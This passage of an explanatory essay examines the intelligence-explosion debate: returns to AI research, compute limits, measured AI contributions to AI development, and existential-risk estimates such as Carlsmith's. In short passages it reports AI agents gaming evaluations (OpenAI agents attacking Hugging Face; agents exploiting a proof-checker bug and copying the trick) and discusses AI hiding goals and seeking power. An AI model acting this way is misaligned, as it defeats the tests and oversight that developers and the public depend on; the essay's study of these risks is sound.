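Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening training, because developers can use efficiency gains to train models faster as well as to train bigger ones. If training became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could be cut to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord's argument doesn't contradict this, since it concerns only whether growth could become infinite.

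He finds it plausible that AI research would first accelerate as AI shortened each cycle, then grow exponentially at machine speed, and finally level off near some limit. If each cycle in the middle stage took a month and doubled A, A would rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Researchers can estimate the returns ratio before AI takes over any research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates, most of them from Epoch AI:

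| Field | Central estimate of the returns ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to advanced AI. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be below one. The last entry in the table is much rougher. It divides a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, neither of which measures research on algorithms very well.

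Most of the estimates cover only training efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise the ratio to about 1 to 4 to allow for better ways of using a trained model and for entirely new abilities. They then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2, because past software improvements came while researchers' computing power was also growing every year, and they want to allow for an explosion in which the hardware stays the same.

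These adjustments are educated guesses, and they are large enough to change the answer. Each doubling of software efficiency would take twice as long as the one before at 0.5, but 71% as long at 2. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" with fixed hardware. That seems a fair reading of their range, though a sceptic could set the adjustments slightly lower and reach the opposite conclusion.

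The ratio also determines how large an explosion would be within a given time. Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, and that software efficiency first doubles in a month. Eth and Davidson regard a month or two as a plausible ballpark, compared with about six months in 2025. If research involves no duplicated effort, the next doublings would go as follows:

| Returns ratio | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
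|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | About 300 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | About 73 days |

Eth and Davidson think growth in the slower case might roughly match the present yearly growth of AI capacity from all sources, including new chips. This growth would happen when AI could already replace its own developers.

The ratio can't stay above one forever, because any given computer has some best possible software, and the ratio falls to zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson, like Chalmers, doubt that this limit is just above the human level. They point out that AI will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. But nobody knows how much, so the models can't predict how far an explosion would go.

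### Would AI run out of computing power for experiments?

The standard model counts only labour as an input to research, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. A million of them might get little done if they had to share a few thousand chips.

Whitfill and Wu study this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research can use labour in place of compute. If σ is above one, enough clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is below one, research effort hits a ceiling when compute stays fixed, however many researchers there are.

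The conditions for an explosion, with a fixed amount of computing power, depend on σ:

| Value of σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| Below 1 | β < 0, meaning that ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. The middle condition is much harder to meet than the standard one. In the accelerating case above, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, growth would slow down instead if compute's weight were more than a third. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, puts that weight at about two-thirds. According to the forum's automated summary, this cuts effective returns to about a third of their previous value, below one.

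To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that they could substitute compute for staff. This version of the analysis gives a σ of 2.58.

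Another version assumes that useful experiments must be about as large as the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, but the companies kept spending a larger share on compute. This suggests they had no good substitute for compute, and the estimated σ is −0.10. Negative values make no sense in the model, but the result is statistically compatible with zero, which would mean extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

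Neither estimate deserves much weight. They come from just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because they had a reported figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, where the number of full-size experiments is research compute divided by training compute. With a fixed ratio, that number is the same in every year.

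The two versions help show that the disagreement is about whether experiments must grow as models improve. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so AI could run more experiments on the same chips. That works if the experiments stay the same size. If researchers must always test ideas on something close to the best current model, the experiments grow as fast as the efficiency gains, and the same chips can run no more of them than before.

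Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. This gives some support to Eth and Davidson's view, although a model's prediction error is easier to extrapolate than its new abilities. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed saving in compute would make research faster but wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change those conditions, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

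A compute bottleneck might also take effect late. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important in the formula Whitfill and Wu use. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the amount of effective research. If σ is 0.9, unlimited labour can raise it about 500-fold. Both values rule out endless acceleration, but the second would still allow a great deal of rapid progress before compute ran short.

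Better data could reduce this uncertainty. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each team makes. Random budgets would avoid a weakness of company records, in which staff, compute and model size all rose together.

### If research keeps getting harder

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of individual researchers usually declines as a field matures. They estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

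Genewein and colleagues reply that needing 18 times as many researchers is a much smaller obstacle if the researchers are software. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI within hours by taking computers away from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

This reply is inadequate, because a company can move computers from other work only once, while the difficulty keeps rising. A better answer is that the growth model already includes rising difficulty, as β. Harder research prevents acceleration only if the difficulty rises faster than the AI workforce can make up for it. Chip research, for example, became far harder, but each doubling of cumulative effort still brought several doublings in performance. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that this returns ratio was about 7 for computer hardware historically and about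 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that these may be somewhat too high.

Each time computers became more powerful, AI researchers could try algorithms that nobody could run before, and the first improvements at each new scale may have been easy to find. With hardware fixed, that supply of easy improvements would stop. Eth and Davidson accept that returns to software research might then diminish much faster than in the past.

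The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption. He is clearly right if "sustained" means continuing to infinity, but an explosion could matter without lasting long. A thousandfold improvement takes only ten doublings, which the accelerating case above completes in 3.3 years. Defenders therefore need λ to stay above β for only about ten doublings. Even this goes beyond the evidence, since no historical estimate covers ten doublings of AI software on fixed hardware.

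### Do the improvements reach the next generation?

An AI's discoveries speed up later research only if somebody puts them to use. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this into a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

In this formula, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, σ (unrelated to substitution) is how much harder that improvement makes it to find the next one, and χ is the fraction of the possible gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. If R is above one, the effects of a small improvement grow from one cycle to the next, and if it is below one, they fade.

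Suppose an advance could raise research productivity by 6% but makes further progress 4% harder. If none of the gain is lost, R is 1.5. If half is lost because people can't review the AI's work fast enough, or because security rules stop the AI from running its own code, R falls to 0.75. In the standard model, a equals λ and σ equals β, so R is the returns ratio multiplied by χ. Estimates of the returns ratio that leave out such losses may therefore make an explosion look too likely.

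An AI that improves itself can lose gains by mistaking a bad change for a good one, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. It needs a reliable way to tell whether each new version is better, and people will find this harder to judge as AI overtakes them. Fixed tests soon become too easy. Strong pressure to score well also leads AI to exploit flaws in the tests, as in the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were trying to do well in an evaluation.

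A 2026 study by Paglieri and colleagues, which Genewein and colleagues describe, shows how quickly cheating can spread among AI agents. The agents were trying to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

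*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews attempts to make language models improve themselves. In one approach, Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains stop after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models often made their reasoning worse when they revised it without outside feedback. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, needs tests designed by people to tell which changes help.

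Much of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024, so it may understate what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that lasting self-improvement may require a system to have an adequate description of its own workings, but they don't claim to have shown that the lack of one is holding current models back. An AI working at a company could also study its successor's code and training records from outside, as human researchers do, without special insight into itself.

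Some possible solutions would need far less human judgement. AI could write new tests for other AIs, or compete against them in games that never become too easy. Researchers could also judge AI by its contributions to science, though those results arrive slowly and would lengthen each cycle.

The evaluation problem is least serious for efficiency, because a computer can easily check whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computation. Judgement is as hard to score in recursive self-improvement as in ordinary training, so the process could produce vast numbers of cheap AI researchers with the same poor judgement. That would still be a labour explosion in Ord's sense, but the extra researchers might spend much of their time on the wrong problems.

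### Recognising an explosion early

Fast progress alone would not show that an explosion had begun. A company can speed up research by buying more chips or hiring more people, and in Burtsev's model neither changes R. R can also rise above one while progress still looks ordinary. In the worked cases above, A was between 2.4 and 3.2 after a year, a difference that measurement error could easily hide.

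Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios that start from 2026. The baseline puts AGI 24 years away, to match expert forecasts, and the other settings are assumptions, so the dates are not predictions:

| Scenario | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't speed up AI research | 24 | 72 |
| R always below one | 21 | 53 |
| R slightly above one for a time | 13 | 12 |
| Strongest feedback | 4.5 | 0.45 |

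In the third scenario, R falls below one again well before AGI, but the temporary boost still makes ASI arrive about 71 years earlier than in the baseline. Even feedback too weak to amplify itself makes ASI arrive 22 years earlier. In each scenario, the time from AGI to ASI shrinks by a larger proportion than the time until AGI, so two people who disagree only slightly about when AGI will arrive could disagree greatly about how soon ASI will follow.

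Delays also limit how fast the feedback works. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to affect later research, its effect can at most double every six months, no matter how many researchers there are. This supports Ord's view that generation time matters a great deal.

Someone who monitors companies one at a time could miss an explosion. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research or shared tools. Neither could sustain an explosion alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

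The choice of measure matters too. Ord points out that a time horizon like METR's could rise towards infinity just because AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. The same AI might still be unable to learn on the job or come up with an original idea.

He also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will diverge, or that it won't. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, progress would be faster than exponential, but it could continue that way forever without reaching infinity. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. Burtsev would look for evidence that each gain in AI's research ability made the next one easier.

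## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI now does much of the routine work of AI research at leading companies, and it probably speeds up that research. A rough calculation suggests that the speedup isn't yet large enough to keep progress accelerating on its own.

It is easy to confuse three quantities:

- the share of research work that AI does;
- the speed-up, or how much faster research goes as a result;
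- the feedback, or how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one.

AI can do a large share of the work and still produce only a modest speed-up. Suppose AI does 80% of a project at ten times human speed, while people do the other 20% at their usual pace. The project then goes

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 5. A large speed-up can also come without lasting acceleration. If later models add nothing to the 3.6, progress jumps once and then slows again as ideas get harder to find.

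Differing definitions of "recursive self-improvement" add to the confusion. In a note for METR (2026), two researchers point out that Elon Musk and others apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic for AI that can develop its successor without people. People who agree about all the facts can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

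### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But this measure counts a line of a routine test the same as a line of a new training method, and engineers still direct and review the work.

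In September, Anthropic published an index that covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

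Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It either led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was at AL5. Even when Claude led, a person still provided the prompt and supervised the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

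The share can also rise when AI takes on extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. If people do 100 units of work and AI adds 35 new ones, AI's share is 26%, although people are doing as much as before. At Anthropic in April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without Claude the company would probably have left most of them undone, so Claude didn't save four years of research time.

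OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. In OpenAI's own data, its agents succeeded at only 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them, so they appear less reliable than the name suggests.

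OpenAI's researchers have greatly increased their use of AI. Willison (2026) shows a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, which is when he guesses staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

### How much faster research goes

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with no AI, counting only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much.

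Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even staff who produce four times as much don't make the whole company four times as fast. Anthropic found that people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, and that its staff came up with far more ideas than the company could pursue.

The gains seem largest on tasks where someone has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so training a real model would not become 52 times as fast.

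Anthropic also had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant no improvement over the weak model alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

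Agents did much worse in the independent trials mentioned earlier, which Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. The agents did all the engineering for two research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that a high score on a fixed measure doesn't guarantee research that experts would accept.

Another Anthropic experiment tested judgement more directly. Researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions where a person had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with the person's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April.

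The 64% applies only to moments when the person had chosen badly, which Anthropic picked deliberately. At 127 other moments, where the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If good and bad moments were equally common, a model with these two success rates would beat the person about 42% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of progress, because both models were tested on the same kind of moment.

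OpenAI's data also show that heavier use of AI needn't bring equally large gains. Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew much more slowly than benchmark trends would predict. Yet the median researcher's daily spending on AI roughly quadrupled between June and late August. Some of that spending may have gone to extra attempts, or to work too new to have produced results.

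### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

The most direct estimate of the feedback comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study by nine economists. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if computing power and the number of human researchers stop growing. In the simplest version of their model, this happens if

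r × e × c > 1

where r is the returns ratio from the previous section. The other two quantities use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The gain in research effort from one extra index point is e, and c measures how much the index rises when software becomes more efficient.

They set r at 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while the people and chips devoted to research also roughly tripled. Data on past models give a c of about 6.5, so the index rises by about 4.5 points each time efficiency doubles. With r at 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points for progress to keep its pace, which requires research effort to grow by about 15% per point.

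Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the gain is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

which is well below 15%. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers roughly ten times as productive.

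This estimate probably exaggerates the gain in research effort. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their productivity, and research also needs chips, whose supply doesn't grow when engineers work faster. The calculation also has a mismatch, since the staff were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The conclusion also depends on other uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a recent estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Putting these numbers into their formula, and still assuming that research inputs triple each year, gives the following strengths of feedback, where a value above 1 means that acceleration sustains itself.

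| How much more productive AI makes researchers | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would lower all these values. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies have published almost nothing about how much of their research budgets goes to this use.

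A bigger weakness is that 9% is an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising quickly. If the first eight of the 16 points had brought no benefit and the last eight all of it, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Nobody has measured when the benefit arrived. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

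The calculation also leaves out revenue. Better AI brings in more money, which pays for more chips and data, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one within research, but it makes the total feedback stronger.

### How an acceleration could fizzle out

Even feedback above the threshold might not last. Suppose that training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process ten times as efficient, the whole job needs

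0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.55

of the original computing power, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. However much AI improves that process, the total can never more than double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

Some improvements are also limited in size. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easy improvements. A company that hands its research to such agents might see a burst of improvements, then very few until people or better agents can make the harder ones.

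Acceleration could also stay narrow. For the feedback to work, AI needs to be good at improving algorithms, but it doesn't need to be able to manage a hospital or negotiate a treaty. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid acceleration is more likely at first in areas such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress limited to those areas would fall short of superintelligence, which has to be broad. However, a narrow system might discover a method that lets AI learn efficiently from experience, and progress could then quickly broaden.

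The METR note does not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It also calls the calculation "very loose". An easy way to improve it would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would help show how soon a shortage of chips would limit AI researchers.

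### The claim that nobody has observed such feedback

A critic could reply that people have predicted an intelligence explosion since 1965 and there is still no sign of one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that no system has shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. In experiments designed to produce it, he writes, systems improved modestly for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and people still supplied every major new idea.

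The claim still holds if read strictly. Anthropic reports no fully autonomous work in any area of research it measured, and the central estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is below the threshold. But the 2026 data make the claim much less reassuring, because feedback can exist and grow long before it sustains itself. El Louadi describes AI progress as something people buy with ever more money and computing power, whereas AI now also does much of the work itself.

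His other evidence is weaker. One of his charts compares a smooth line of "observed" progress with the sudden jumps that an explosion would produce. He calculated the line by putting the growth of computing power into a scaling law, a formula that has no sudden jumps, so the line would have been smooth whatever had happened in AI companies.

El Louadi also notes that annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while models' yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%. Over roughly the same period, AI agents became able to complete much longer tasks.

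The absence of an intelligence explosion over the past sixty years is also weak evidence against a future one. For most of that time, no machine could do any AI research, so Good's argument gave no reason to expect an explosion. The informative period began only in 2025, when agents started to do a substantial part of that research.

Faster AI progress does not by itself prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic points out that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. But companies also spent far more on chips and staff over that period, and either increase could have caused some of the change.

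### What researchers expect

In surveys taken before these measurements, researchers thought AI would likely go well beyond human level after reaching it, though not immediately. In Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, the median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence.

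These answers don't directly give the probability of getting from AGI to ASI. AI Impacts counted machines as "vastly better" if they were either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a large fall in price alone would have counted. The question also starts from high-level machine intelligence, which is harder to reach than AGI.

The 2022 survey also described an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Because the argument is about what would follow from automation, someone could agree with it and still expect automation to take many decades.

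Forecasts about the near future differ in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These predictions could all be reasonable, because an AI that builds its successor doesn't necessarily make progress three times as fast. It might work at about the same pace as the people it replaces, or spend much of its time waiting for experiments.

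In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

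Many of the same people doubted that growth would be explosive. In 16 interviews, participants raised technical constraints, most often a shortage of computing power. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many of both. Later results from Anthropic and Kirgis fit this expectation fairly well.

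The clearest disagreement was between researchers at leading AI companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, and academics, who more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they discussed the subject regularly and their managers encouraged it. One participant said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

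Each side has an explanation for the other's view. People in companies have watched earlier objections fail and have used models that outsiders haven't seen. But companies also attract believers and need to impress investors, while academics gain respect by finding weaknesses in big claims. These explanations cast some doubt on both groups' judgement, but they don't prove either group wrong.

The interviews can't show how common either view is. Only 25 of the 182 invited researchers accepted, and ten of them came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Others had already published on the subject, so they were probably more likely than a typical researcher to take it seriously. A single author developed the categories for the answers, and Claude helped sort participants into some of them.

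The divide may also be hard to close with better evidence. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, warns that highly automated AI research could become a source of "major strategic surprise". If companies keep such models to themselves, academics will have to rely on whatever figures the companies choose to publish to judge how strong the feedback is.

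## How does doubt about AGI change the size of the existential risk?

Doubt about AGI lowers the estimated risk from superintelligence, but moderate doubt lowers it only moderately. Someone who gives AGI a one-in-five chance might still put that risk at about 1%. Some dangerous uses of AI need neither AGI nor superintelligence, so doubt about either has little effect on the risk from those uses.

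### The risk as a product

The chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe is

P(catastrophe through ASI) = P(AGI) × P(ASI given AGI) × P(catastrophe given ASI)

The table uses invented inputs to show how the formula behaves:

| Chance of AGI | Chance of ASI given AGI | Chance of catastrophe given ASI | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
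| 1 in 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.04% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100. A sceptic who gives it 20% would cut her estimate of the existential risk to a quarter of what it would be at 80%. To lower that estimate to one in a million by doubting AGI alone, she would have to be 99.998% sure that it won't arrive. The objections to AGI don't justify that much confidence, since they all have serious replies and forecasters have often underestimated AI.

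Neither 4% nor 1% is necessarily the right answer. The last two rows change only the chance that ASI would cause a catastrophe, and the risk ranges from 0.04% to 20%. Someone who is confident that people could control ASI can therefore reach a very low estimate without doubting that AGI is reachable. The chance that ASI would cause a catastrophe is the least known of the three, because researchers can measure progress towards AGI, but nobody has observed a superintelligence.

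The probabilities also have to cover the same period. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Using that 10% to estimate the risk over a century would understate the risk, because ASI could also arrive more than two years after HLMI.

### Carlsmith's estimate

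Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a longer chain to estimate the chance that AI will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers "APS systems", which have three properties:

- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- They make and carry out plans.
- They understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

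An APS system could be bad at most other things, so it doesn't have to be an AGI. The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
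| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for building APS systems is his own forecast of AI progress. He doesn't defend it in detail and encourages readers to substitute theirs. He gives 80% to strong incentives to build them because planning seems useful for many jobs. He leaves the remaining 20% for the possibility that specialised systems could do those jobs, with none of them being an APS system.

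He finds it much harder to judge how difficult it would be to build safe systems. Training selects AI that behaves well on some measure, but developers don't directly control or understand the goals the AI acquires. On the other hand, training strongly against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot, and testing should reveal many of the remaining problems. A system could hide its goals until people put it to use, but only if it cared about being used and nobody noticed the deception.

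If unsafe systems are easier to build, he expects the least careful developers to use them and others to feel pressure to follow. People would probably see smaller accidents first, though, and might respond to them. Damage of $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he gives a 40% chance that a failure of that size would grow into a complete loss of human power. He leaves a 5% chance that the future would turn out well even then, with AI in charge.

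Leaving out the 65% for APS systems, Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 7.9%. Someone certain of APS systems would get that total, while someone who gives them a 20% chance would get 1.6%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in AI progress can't fully explain that increase, because even certainty about APS systems would leave the product below 8%.

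Doubt about AGI has even less effect on this estimate if APS systems arrive before AGI. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not necessarily APS systems, but their ability to plan makes a 65% chance of such systems by 2070 look low.

Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on his numbers. When he entered low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the arguments he had in mind. He adds that most people he discusses the subject with are worried about it, which may have influenced him.

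### How multiplying probabilities can mislead

Multiplication doesn't require the steps to be independent, but each probability has to take the earlier steps as given. People find this hard. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that machine intelligence is easy or hard to improve:

| | Chance of AGI | Chance of ASI given AGI | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it is easy | 90% | 80% | 72% |
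| If it is hard | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Simple average | 50% | 45% | 36.5% |

The true chance of both AGI and ASI is 36.5%, not the 22.5% she gets by multiplying her average answers. AGI's arrival would be strong evidence that improvement is easy, so she should then raise her estimate for ASI to 73%.

The same connection gives growing doubt a larger effect. If she comes to think there is only a 20% chance that improvement is easy, her chance of AGI falls by about half, from 50% to 26%. Her chance of both AGI and ASI falls by more than half, from 36.5% to about 15%. The first table keeps the other inputs fixed, so it may understate how much a sceptic should lower her estimate.

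Another complaint is that multiplying a long chain of premises makes the final probability too low, because people are often reluctant to give any premise more than 90%. Ten premises at 90% each multiply to about 35%, but if each deserved 99%, the result should be about 90%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

To check for it, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement isn't very reassuring, since he was already used to the longer version. Shortening an argument can also hide steps that all have to happen.

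A single chain of premises also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for similar scenarios in which one of his premises is false. For example, scientists might build an APS system out of curiosity even without a strong incentive. His estimate excludes the possibility that people use obedient AI to seize power.

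With several independent routes, the total risk is 100% minus the chance of avoiding every one of them. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 4% risk, AI-assisted biological weapons 2% and AI-assisted dictatorship 1%. The total is then

1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 6.9%

If doubt about AGI cuts the risk from superintelligence to 1% and leaves the other risks unchanged, the total falls to about 4%. These inputs are invented too, but they show why a fourfold reduction in one risk may not halve the total.

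### What researchers estimate

Some surveys include a direct question about the overall risk. In its December 2024 round, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio.

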